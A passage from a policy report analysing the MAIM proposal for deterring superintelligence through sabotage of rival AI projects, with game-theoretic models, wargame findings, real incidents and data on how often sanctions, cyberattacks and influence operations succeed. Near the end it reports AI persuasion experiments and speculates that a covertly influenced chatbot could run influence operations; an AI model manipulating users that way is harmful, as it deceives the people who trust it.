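Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

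The grid example supports a narrower point than the deterrence proposal needs. A vague threat can work when the forbidden act is as obvious as causing a national blackout, but a foreign government might not notice when people stopped directing a laboratory's research. For this reason, MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Inspectors can count those, but this earlier limit would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

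### How much time sabotage would buy

Developers watch a training run closely, so MIRI expects them to notice interference and return to the last good copy of the model. Damaging the hardware would also have limited effect. By MIRI's figures, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread over sites with different owners and equipment, and an operator who saw an attack spreading could switch off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere.

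A small calculation with invented numbers shows what sabotage would have to achieve. Suppose that the leading state is six months ahead and that sabotage costs it a fifth of its working time. The trailing state then gains 0.2 months of progress every month and needs

6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months

to catch up, provided the leader neither improves its defences nor hits back. If the leader slows its rival by the same fraction, the gap never closes.

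Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, raise a deeper problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme. A state that ignores the threat and suffers the attack loses its programme too, so it may as well try. In symbols, let *G* be the value of winning the race, *I* the investment at risk and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project. Racing is still worthwhile if

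(1 − *s*)*G* > *I*.

If *G* is 100 and *I* is 5, the threat deters only when sabotage would succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. The more valuable superintelligence is, the harder it is to deter anyone from building it, and MAIM is based on the assumption that it is extremely valuable. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would have to include punishment beyond the loss of the project, which is much more dangerous.

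Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state can direct its threats at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and so push its rival towards safer ones. A rival that wants to continue anyway has to spend resources on protection, and if it also refuses to talk, other governments learn something about its intentions. They see the purpose as gaining some years to negotiate a better arrangement. This argument is more plausible than the original claim that no power would dare to attempt dominance. But the value of sabotage then depends on whether governments use the extra time to negotiate, and attacking each other's laboratories might not encourage them to.

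### Who did it, and what happens next

A victim of sabotage may not know whom to blame. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attackers harder to identify, because it could imitate another country's hackers. An attacker who is identified has to fear retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage American AI would not be credible.

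Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage can stop a project whoever is responsible, and the possibility of sabotage can discourage investment. But they also write that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These two arguments are hard to combine. An anonymous attack can't convey that warning, and if it looks like an accident, the victim won't even know that somebody objects. If the attacker privately admits responsibility, the rival will understand the warning but may also retaliate.

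Ordinary failures make sabotage harder to identify. Meta reported that training of its Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in one 54-day period, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. With so many faults, sabotage could go unnoticed, and a nervous government could mistake ordinary failures for sabotage.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence, and they expect international norms to move that way. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is currently a normal, legitimate business, unlike firing missiles at data centres. They have the stronger case under current law, because it is hard to treat training a model as an armed attack that justifies self-defence.

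### The pressure to strike early

Arnold describes how fear could escalate when each government expects the other to attack if it believes superintelligence is near, and so considers attacking first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes a warning by Rehman and colleagues of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The reasoning is easier to follow with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, *D* the damage this would do, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *E* the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking pays if

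*psD* > *E*.

If *D* is 100, *E* is 5 and sabotage works half the time, a government gains by attacking once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. It would attack even if it thought the alarm was almost 90 per cent likely to be false. If sabotage worked 95 per cent of the time, as deterrence required in the earlier example, the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. Better sabotage therefore makes the threat more effective but also makes a mistaken attack more likely. The prospect of severe retaliation raises the threshold, but critics of Hendrycks and Khoja can hardly count on this while also arguing that nobody would know whom to retaliate against.

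Hendrycks and Khoja think that early or mistaken attacks are more likely without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. On this view, the lower steps of the ladder give frightened governments options short of war. As in the worked example with the prize of 100, these steps help only if the government would otherwise have fought.

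*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), another MIRI publication, compares four possible futures for AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, though they expect such a world to develop AI more slowly and to face little danger from misuse. AI laboratories would also need enough security to keep terrorists out while remaining vulnerable to foreign governments, which would be difficult to achieve. These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour an international halt, an option they rate as having a low risk of war.

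### What simulation games found

No state has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have used role-play to study the situation. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, a board game in which teams usually play technology companies and governments, such as the United States and China. Its developers published their conclusions in 2024, based on the experience of the people who had run 43 games over four years.

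According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), companies generally ended up in a race and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The organisers had become more concerned about this over time. In their experience, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and they increased instability.

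These results show that informed people can find a preventive attack sensible, which theory alone can't show. They don't show how often real leaders would. The findings rest on what facilitators observed, not on a controlled comparison of different games, and "sometimes" doesn't specify a rate. The game was designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players arrive expecting AI to become dangerous, and they don't have to fear an actual nuclear war.

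MIRI's essay describes a different pattern in other tabletop exercises, including one based on AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. The writer had not seen a game in which even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was limited.

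In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did. The following payoffs are invented, but they have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

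| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

By sabotaging, the United States gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China sabotages too. China is in the same position, so both sabotage and get 2 each. Root finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeated rounds often help players cooperate, but only if both expect the game to continue. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

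Katzke and Futerman instead call the game a trust dilemma, because a state that "wins" the race may lose control of its AI or see its own political system collapse. Suppose this reduces the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 2.5. Each state's best response is then to do whatever its rival does. With these numbers, each should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. The main difference between the two models is therefore how attractive victory would be, and no simulation can settle that. In a trust dilemma, however, inspections have a clear purpose, because they can raise each side's confidence above the two-thirds threshold.

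### Reassurance instead of threats

Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat distrust as fixed, although a state could try to reduce it. In the model of early attack, a rival's strength matters only if the rival would use it. If *q* is the chance that it would, attacking pays when

*pqsD* > *E*.

If *p* is 30 per cent, *s* and *q* are 50 per cent, *D* is 100 and *E* is 5, the left-hand side is 7.5 and the state attacks. If reassurance lowers *q* to 30 per cent, the left-hand side falls to 4.5 and the state waits. The United States would only have to convince China that it was somewhat less threatening than China had feared, not that it was harmless.

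Even reassuring rivals is difficult because of the commitment problem. A government could spend a large sum to demonstrate good faith, but one that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gladly spend as much to avoid an early attack, since it would gain even more from the delay. Public promises are only slightly better. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the president themselves.

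Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on later behaviour. The United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise. Few deposits would be large enough to restrain an aggressive government, because they would have to be worth more than the world dominance it could gain by breaking that promise.

A stronger method is to make the harmful act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help subjugate another country. In a modest version, developers would write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Patell and Guest describe this as a signal rather than a guarantee. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, a rival would have to verify that no secret model existed, and an AI restricted to civilian science might still invent something with military uses. The restriction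 would also have to persist when one generation of AI helped build the next. Patell and Guest suggest combining several imperfect measures, and they don't claim that restraint is the best strategy.

Mazarr argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, in which the superpowers avoided direct war because neither could escape retaliation by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each disperse, protect and duplicate its important systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, and they do not try to slow the race.

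In the model, resilience lowers *s*, so an attack becomes less worthwhile. It also makes a bid for dominance safer, so Hendrycks and Khoja treat a heavily protected project as a warning. Which effect matters more depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, leaving no moment at which one country could disarm the rest. If that is right, protection mostly prevents foolish attacks, but if an intelligence recursion could produce a sudden leap, protection might help the leader complete it.

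American experts seem to prefer protection. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research took part in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), and their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Some of the study's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but officials in any country would be unlikely to campaign to keep its laboratories vulnerable.

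According to CNAS (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Governments can use such a channel to explain a suspicious event, but private statements are weak evidence of intentions because they are easy to make insincerely.

### Pressure from countries outside the race

Countries that can't build frontier AI may fear whichever country wins the AI race. In 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence altogether, proposed that these "middle powers" form a coalition. Its members would restrict trade with states that kept pursuing superintelligence, and the pressure would grow as more countries joined.

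The idea has some economic basis. The leading states need Dutch chip-printing machines, South Korean memory and materials for chip plants, many of which come from Japan. Trade restrictions are also open and reversible, so they avoid the problem of anonymous attacks. A coalition without an AI project of its own could more easily convince both Washington and Beijing that it wasn't trying to win.

A middle-power embargo would be vulnerable because its members depend on the United States. South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain American technology, which gives Washington legal means to retaliate. CoCom struggled to make its members comply even though the strongest one led the embargo. A middle-power coalition would be acting against the strongest countries, and any member that kept selling would gain the customers that the others lost.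 The embargo would also take effect slowly, because the leading states could keep using the chips they already had.

### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have sabotaged the training of a frontier AI model. Several real attacks resemble parts of the MAIM scenario, but none fits it.

On 27 January 2025, when its app topped Apple's American download chart, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese security researchers later linked some of the traffic to HailBot and RapperBot, two networks of hijacked devices. Such networks flood a website with requests, which can keep customers out but doesn't affect how a company trains its models. Chinese media emphasised that attacks had come from American internet addresses, but that is poor evidence of government involvement, since criminals rent these networks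 to anyone who pays. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running RapperBot as such a business.

The physical attacks came in the first days of March 2026, during the open war that followed the United States and Israel's attack on Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The damage disrupted cloud services in the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere. The sites were commercial, and no public evidence suggests that Iran was trying to stop a frontier model. Both sides of the MAIM debate can still find support in the attacks. Fairly cheap weapons disabled expensive buildings, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect, but customers with copies in other regions could carry on, as their critics would expect.

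The closest technical precedent is fast16, a sabotage tool from about 2005. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of it in April 2026. The tool altered the results of specialised engineering calculations and could spread to other computers at the same site, so that a second machine might confirm the wrong answer. A file that hackers leaked from the NSA in 2017 mentions the tool's name, which suggests an American connection but doesn't prove one. The researchers could not show what damage the tool had done.

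The fast16 analysis suggests a weakness in MIRI's argument that developers can return to a saved copy of their model. To do that, they must know when the errors began, and a tool that makes small, consistent errors is meant to hide this. But AI developers constantly test their models, and training tolerates a fair amount of random error, so a method that ruined an engineering calculation might do much less damage to an AI project.

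In April 2025 MIRI asked why governments had not already gone beyond export controls to stop each other's AI development. Mazarr argues that neither Washington nor Beijing yet sees a decisive defeat approaching. American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a long competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Governments may also prefer theft to sabotage because theft gives them something they can use.

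Sabotage may also have already happened without outsiders knowing. An attack disguised as faulty hardware might fool the developer, and a company that discovered an attack might prefer not to tell its investors. Stuxnet was discovered three years after its earliest known version, and about two decades passed before anyone publicly explained what fast16 did.

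## How often sanctions, cyberattacks and influence operations work

The best-known cases are a poor guide to how often hybrid measures work, because people mostly remember spectacular successes and failures. Political scientists have therefore tried to collect every known sanction, and many cyberattacks, and to score them by consistent rules. Their estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4 per cent to more than 50 per cent, mainly because they disagree about what counts as success.

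### One third, or one in twenty-three

The most widely cited estimate is that about a third of sanctions work at least partly. It comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000, counted as 204 observations because some had several targets or goals. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the government imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, which 70 of the 204 observations achieved.

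A score of 9 (3 × 3) means that the sender partly achieved its goal and that the sanctions helped substantially. A sender that fully achieved its goal, but mostly by other means, scores 8 (4 × 2), which counts as a failure.

| Goal of the sanctions | Observations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51 per cent |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 31 per cent |
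| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 21 per cent |
| Weaker military potential | 29 | 31 per cent |
| Another major policy change | 33 | 30 per cent |

Technology embargoes belong in the fourth group, whose success rate is misleading because seven of its nine successes also involved military force, a show of force or covert action. Three of those seven come from the two world wars. Only two of the 15 attempts without such backing succeeded, both of them American efforts in the 1970s to stop South Korea and Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons. Both countries relied on the United States for protection. The CoCom embargo against the Soviet Union scored 6, and the parallel embargo against China scored 2. Across all goals, sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two sides had been on cordial terms and in 19 per cent where they had been hostile.

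In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, the concession followed the sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation was more credible. Only five of the 40 cases met these criteria. In 18 others, Pape found that force had decided the outcome, as when British troops retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. In eight cases the target had made no meaningful concession, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to decide.

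Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4 per cent. Pape also calculated a rate of 6 per cent after removing 30 cases that did not belong in the data. But he rechecked only the 40 claimed successes, not the 75 claimed failures, so his recount could only lower the number of successes. Most of his corrections still look reasonable. For example, it is hard to see what sanctions added when an army had already conquered the target.

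Kimberly Ann Elliott, who worked on the original study, replied to Pape in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. She argued that the study tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it by themselves. The first question is sensible for a government that plans to use several kinds of pressure at once, but the second, which Pape asked, is more useful to a government that hopes to avoid using force.

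### Taiwan's reactor fuel

In August 1976 the United States held up a shipment of nuclear fuel to Taiwan, along with licences for two new reactors. It wanted Taiwan to stop reprocessing spent fuel, which yields plutonium that can be used in bombs. Early the next year Taiwan dismantled a reprocessing facility. Hufbauer and colleagues gave this case 16 points, the highest possible score.

Pape coded the same case as a failure, because Taiwan had kept reprocessing at a larger, secret plant. A spy revealed this to the United States, and in 1988 Taiwan closed the plant and gave up its plutonium, which according to Pape was enough for at least ten weapons. Pape found no evidence of an economic threat in 1988 and thought Taiwan might have feared a Chinese invasion or the loss of American protection.

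The two sides agree on most of these events, and the 1990 edition of the sanctions study even mentions what happened in 1988. The verdict depends on the date at which the coder judges the outcome. Taiwan had apparently given in by 1977, but by 1987 it had evidently cheated, and it never built a bomb. The same problem affects any verdict on Iran's 2015 agreement.

Even a researcher who codes the Taiwan case as a success can't be sure what caused it. Pape mentions in a footnote that the United States covertly sabotaged Taiwan's nuclear research between 1975 and 1978. If the programme slowed in those years, nobody can say how much of the delay came from the missing fuel and how much from the sabotage.

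### Settlements, threats and missing endings

A third dataset shows that two defensible choices about how to count cases can double the success rate, even when the coders stay the same. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) collected 1,412 cases, including threats that were never carried out. According to their results, reproduced in the course text *Chapter 3 Sanctions Effectiveness*, the target gave in at least partly in 384 cases, or 27 per cent. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the rate to 41 per cent. Also leaving out the 388 cases whose final outcome is missing raises it to 56 per cent.

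Counting only imposed sanctions, and not threats, makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because the countries most willing to give in do so before sanctions are imposed. Suppose that governments threaten 100 countries, 40 give in at once, and the governments then sanction the other 60. If 12 of those later yield, imposed sanctions worked in 20 per cent of cases, but the policy of threatening and then imposing them worked in 52 per cent.

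This correction hardly applies to the American chip controls of 2022, because Washington did not first offer China a way to avoid them. It matters more for China's mineral exports. If fear of losing them persuaded Washington not to blacklist DeepSeek in 2025, a list of imposed sanctions would omit that success.

The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base (2025), whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It records whether each sanction ended in success, failure or a settlement. According to the 2020 paper that introduced the database, the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Governments nevertheless had about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, three times as many as a decade earlier (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, *Economic Sanctions*, 2024). The United States accounts for almost half of all cases in most years.

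One reason for the growth may be that sanctions can serve a purpose at home. Hufbauer and colleagues think sanctions imposed to satisfy voters usually do so as soon as a government announces them, whatever the target does. Felbermayr and colleagues also note that expectations of sanctions have become more modest. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to make Russia leave, and most still supported them.

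The database is of little use for judging sanctions in a technology rivalry. It sorts official aims into nine groups, such as ending a war or defending human rights, but has no group for slowing a rival's technology. It doesn't distinguish between products, so it records a ban on chips like any other partial trade ban. It also leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China has often used.

### Cyberattacks

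The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built the main dataset of cyber operations between rival states. They examined 192 episodes and found that 11 (5.7 per cent) led to an observable concession, according to Comment Central's review of their book *Cyber Strategy*.

*Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) examines cyber operations between 2000 and 2014 and distinguishes three kinds. Disruption is low-effort harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic. Espionage steals information. Degradation damages the target's systems or destroys data. Stuxnet, for example, was meant to damage centrifuges. The study found that disruption and espionage did not visibly change the target's behaviour in the near term. Targets rarely made concessions. When they did, it was often after degradation, and the attacker was usually the United States.

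The reviewer calls the 5.7 per cent figure misleading, and it does need care, because a spy who copies a chip design makes no demand that the victim could concede. In a later version of the data, described in Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, espionage makes up 61 per cent of 433 incidents, disruption 28 per cent and degradation about 11 per cent. If the 192 earlier episodes had the same mix, only about 75 of them were anything other than spying. Eleven concessions out of 75 would be about 15 per cent, which is still low but more than double the published rate.

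Even those concessions may not be due to hacking. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues conclude from the newer data that people tend to exaggerate the impact of cyber operations, which often accompany larger pressure campaigns. When a state gives in to a combination of sanctions, military threats and malware, it seldom explains which one led it to do so.

The data also include only operations that someone discovered and attributed to a state. This probably distorts the results for sabotage more than for harassment, because a website flooded with traffic is an obvious attack, while sabotage can pass for an accident. But sabotage that the victim never noticed couldn't have produced a concession.

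### Russian accounts and AI-written messages

No comparable list of influence operations exists, because their effects are so hard to determine. In the best study of a single operation, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts before the 2016 presidential election.

Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and reconstructed what each person could have seen from the accounts they followed. This let them compare changes in opinion between people with high and low exposure to posts from Russian influence accounts. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian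 accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study was not an experiment, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not measure. It covered only Twitter and left out Russia's theft and publication of Democratic Party emails, which American newspapers reported at length. The study makes a large effect of the Twitter posts unlikely, but it can't rule out a very small one. Donald Trump's victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes in three states, and a survey of 1,500 people can't detect a shift of that size.

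Experiments with AI have found larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had American voters talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed.

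*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

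In these experiments, researchers paid people to read or talk, so the results only measure what happens once someone has started. Covert operators have to find their own audience, and the fake accounts that attacked American data centres failed to find one. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began using an OpenAI model in 2023. The site went on to publish many more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as its earlier articles. AI made the propaganda easier to produce, but it didn't solve the problem of getting people to visit the site.

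Influence operations would work more often if operators could hold long conversations with many people who trusted them. A popular chatbot that a foreign government could secretly influence would be better suited to this than a network of accounts without followers.

### Giving in and falling behind

Most of these numbers measure whether a target gave in or changed its mind. A technology embargo can succeed without either, because its purpose is to delay the target. Pape doesn't count such embargoes as economic sanctions because they make no conditional demand. Hufbauer and colleagues include them, and code as failures the American nuclear sanctions against India, Pakistan and Iran and the later ones against North Korea. But they also write that withholding key components had "no doubt added years" to each programme, though they don't estimate how many.

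A delay is harder to measure than a concession, because you have to guess when the country would otherwise have got the technology. One rough approach is to compare similar projects from different periods. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970, and about 17 years if they began later. Export controls on nuclear equipment became much stricter in the 1970s, which fits the idea that they slowed proliferators. But Hymans mainly blames bad management by the governments that started the later projects, and the later average isn't very reliable because only a handful of those projects succeeded.

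Economists have more data on innovation, usually patents and company accounts. Their findings give some support to the argument that denial encourages the target to develop substitutes:

- Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that China's restrictions on rare earth exports led to a surge of innovation outside China in industries that depend on these metals. Exports from those industries rose too.
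- Réka Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied Napoleon's wars with Britain, which cut parts of France off from British cotton yarn more than others. The regions that lost the most trade expanded mechanised spinning faster.
- Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, found that in fields where the two countries' technology had drifted apart, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value.

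The third result is the most relevant to AI and the most ambiguous. More patents could mean Chinese engineers were catching up, or that they were reinventing things they used to buy. The lower productivity suggests that at least some of the patented work was reinvention. The other two studies concern a raw material and a fairly simple machine, both easier to replace than advanced chipmaking equipment.

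Controls also affect innovation in the country that imposes them. A study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues (2024) found that American suppliers lost about 2.5 per cent of their market value, or about $130 billion in total, when the government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. The suppliers did not make up for the loss by finding new customers in friendly countries, and lower income can eventually reduce their research.

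None of these studies states a delay in months, and none measures what the chip controls have done to Chinese AI models. A calculation with invented numbers shows why an early estimate could mislead anyway. Suppose a ban sets a country back 12 months at once but also pushes it to build its own industry, which then lets it progress 10 per cent faster than it otherwise would have. It makes up 0.1 months every month, so it needs

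12 ÷ 0.1 = 120 months

to recover the lost ground. A researcher who measured the effect after two years would find a delay of 9.6 months and call the ban a success. After ten years the delay would be gone, and after that the country would be ahead of where it would have been without the ban. A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years could reasonably accept that exchange, but if the race lasts for decades, the same ban would help its rival.
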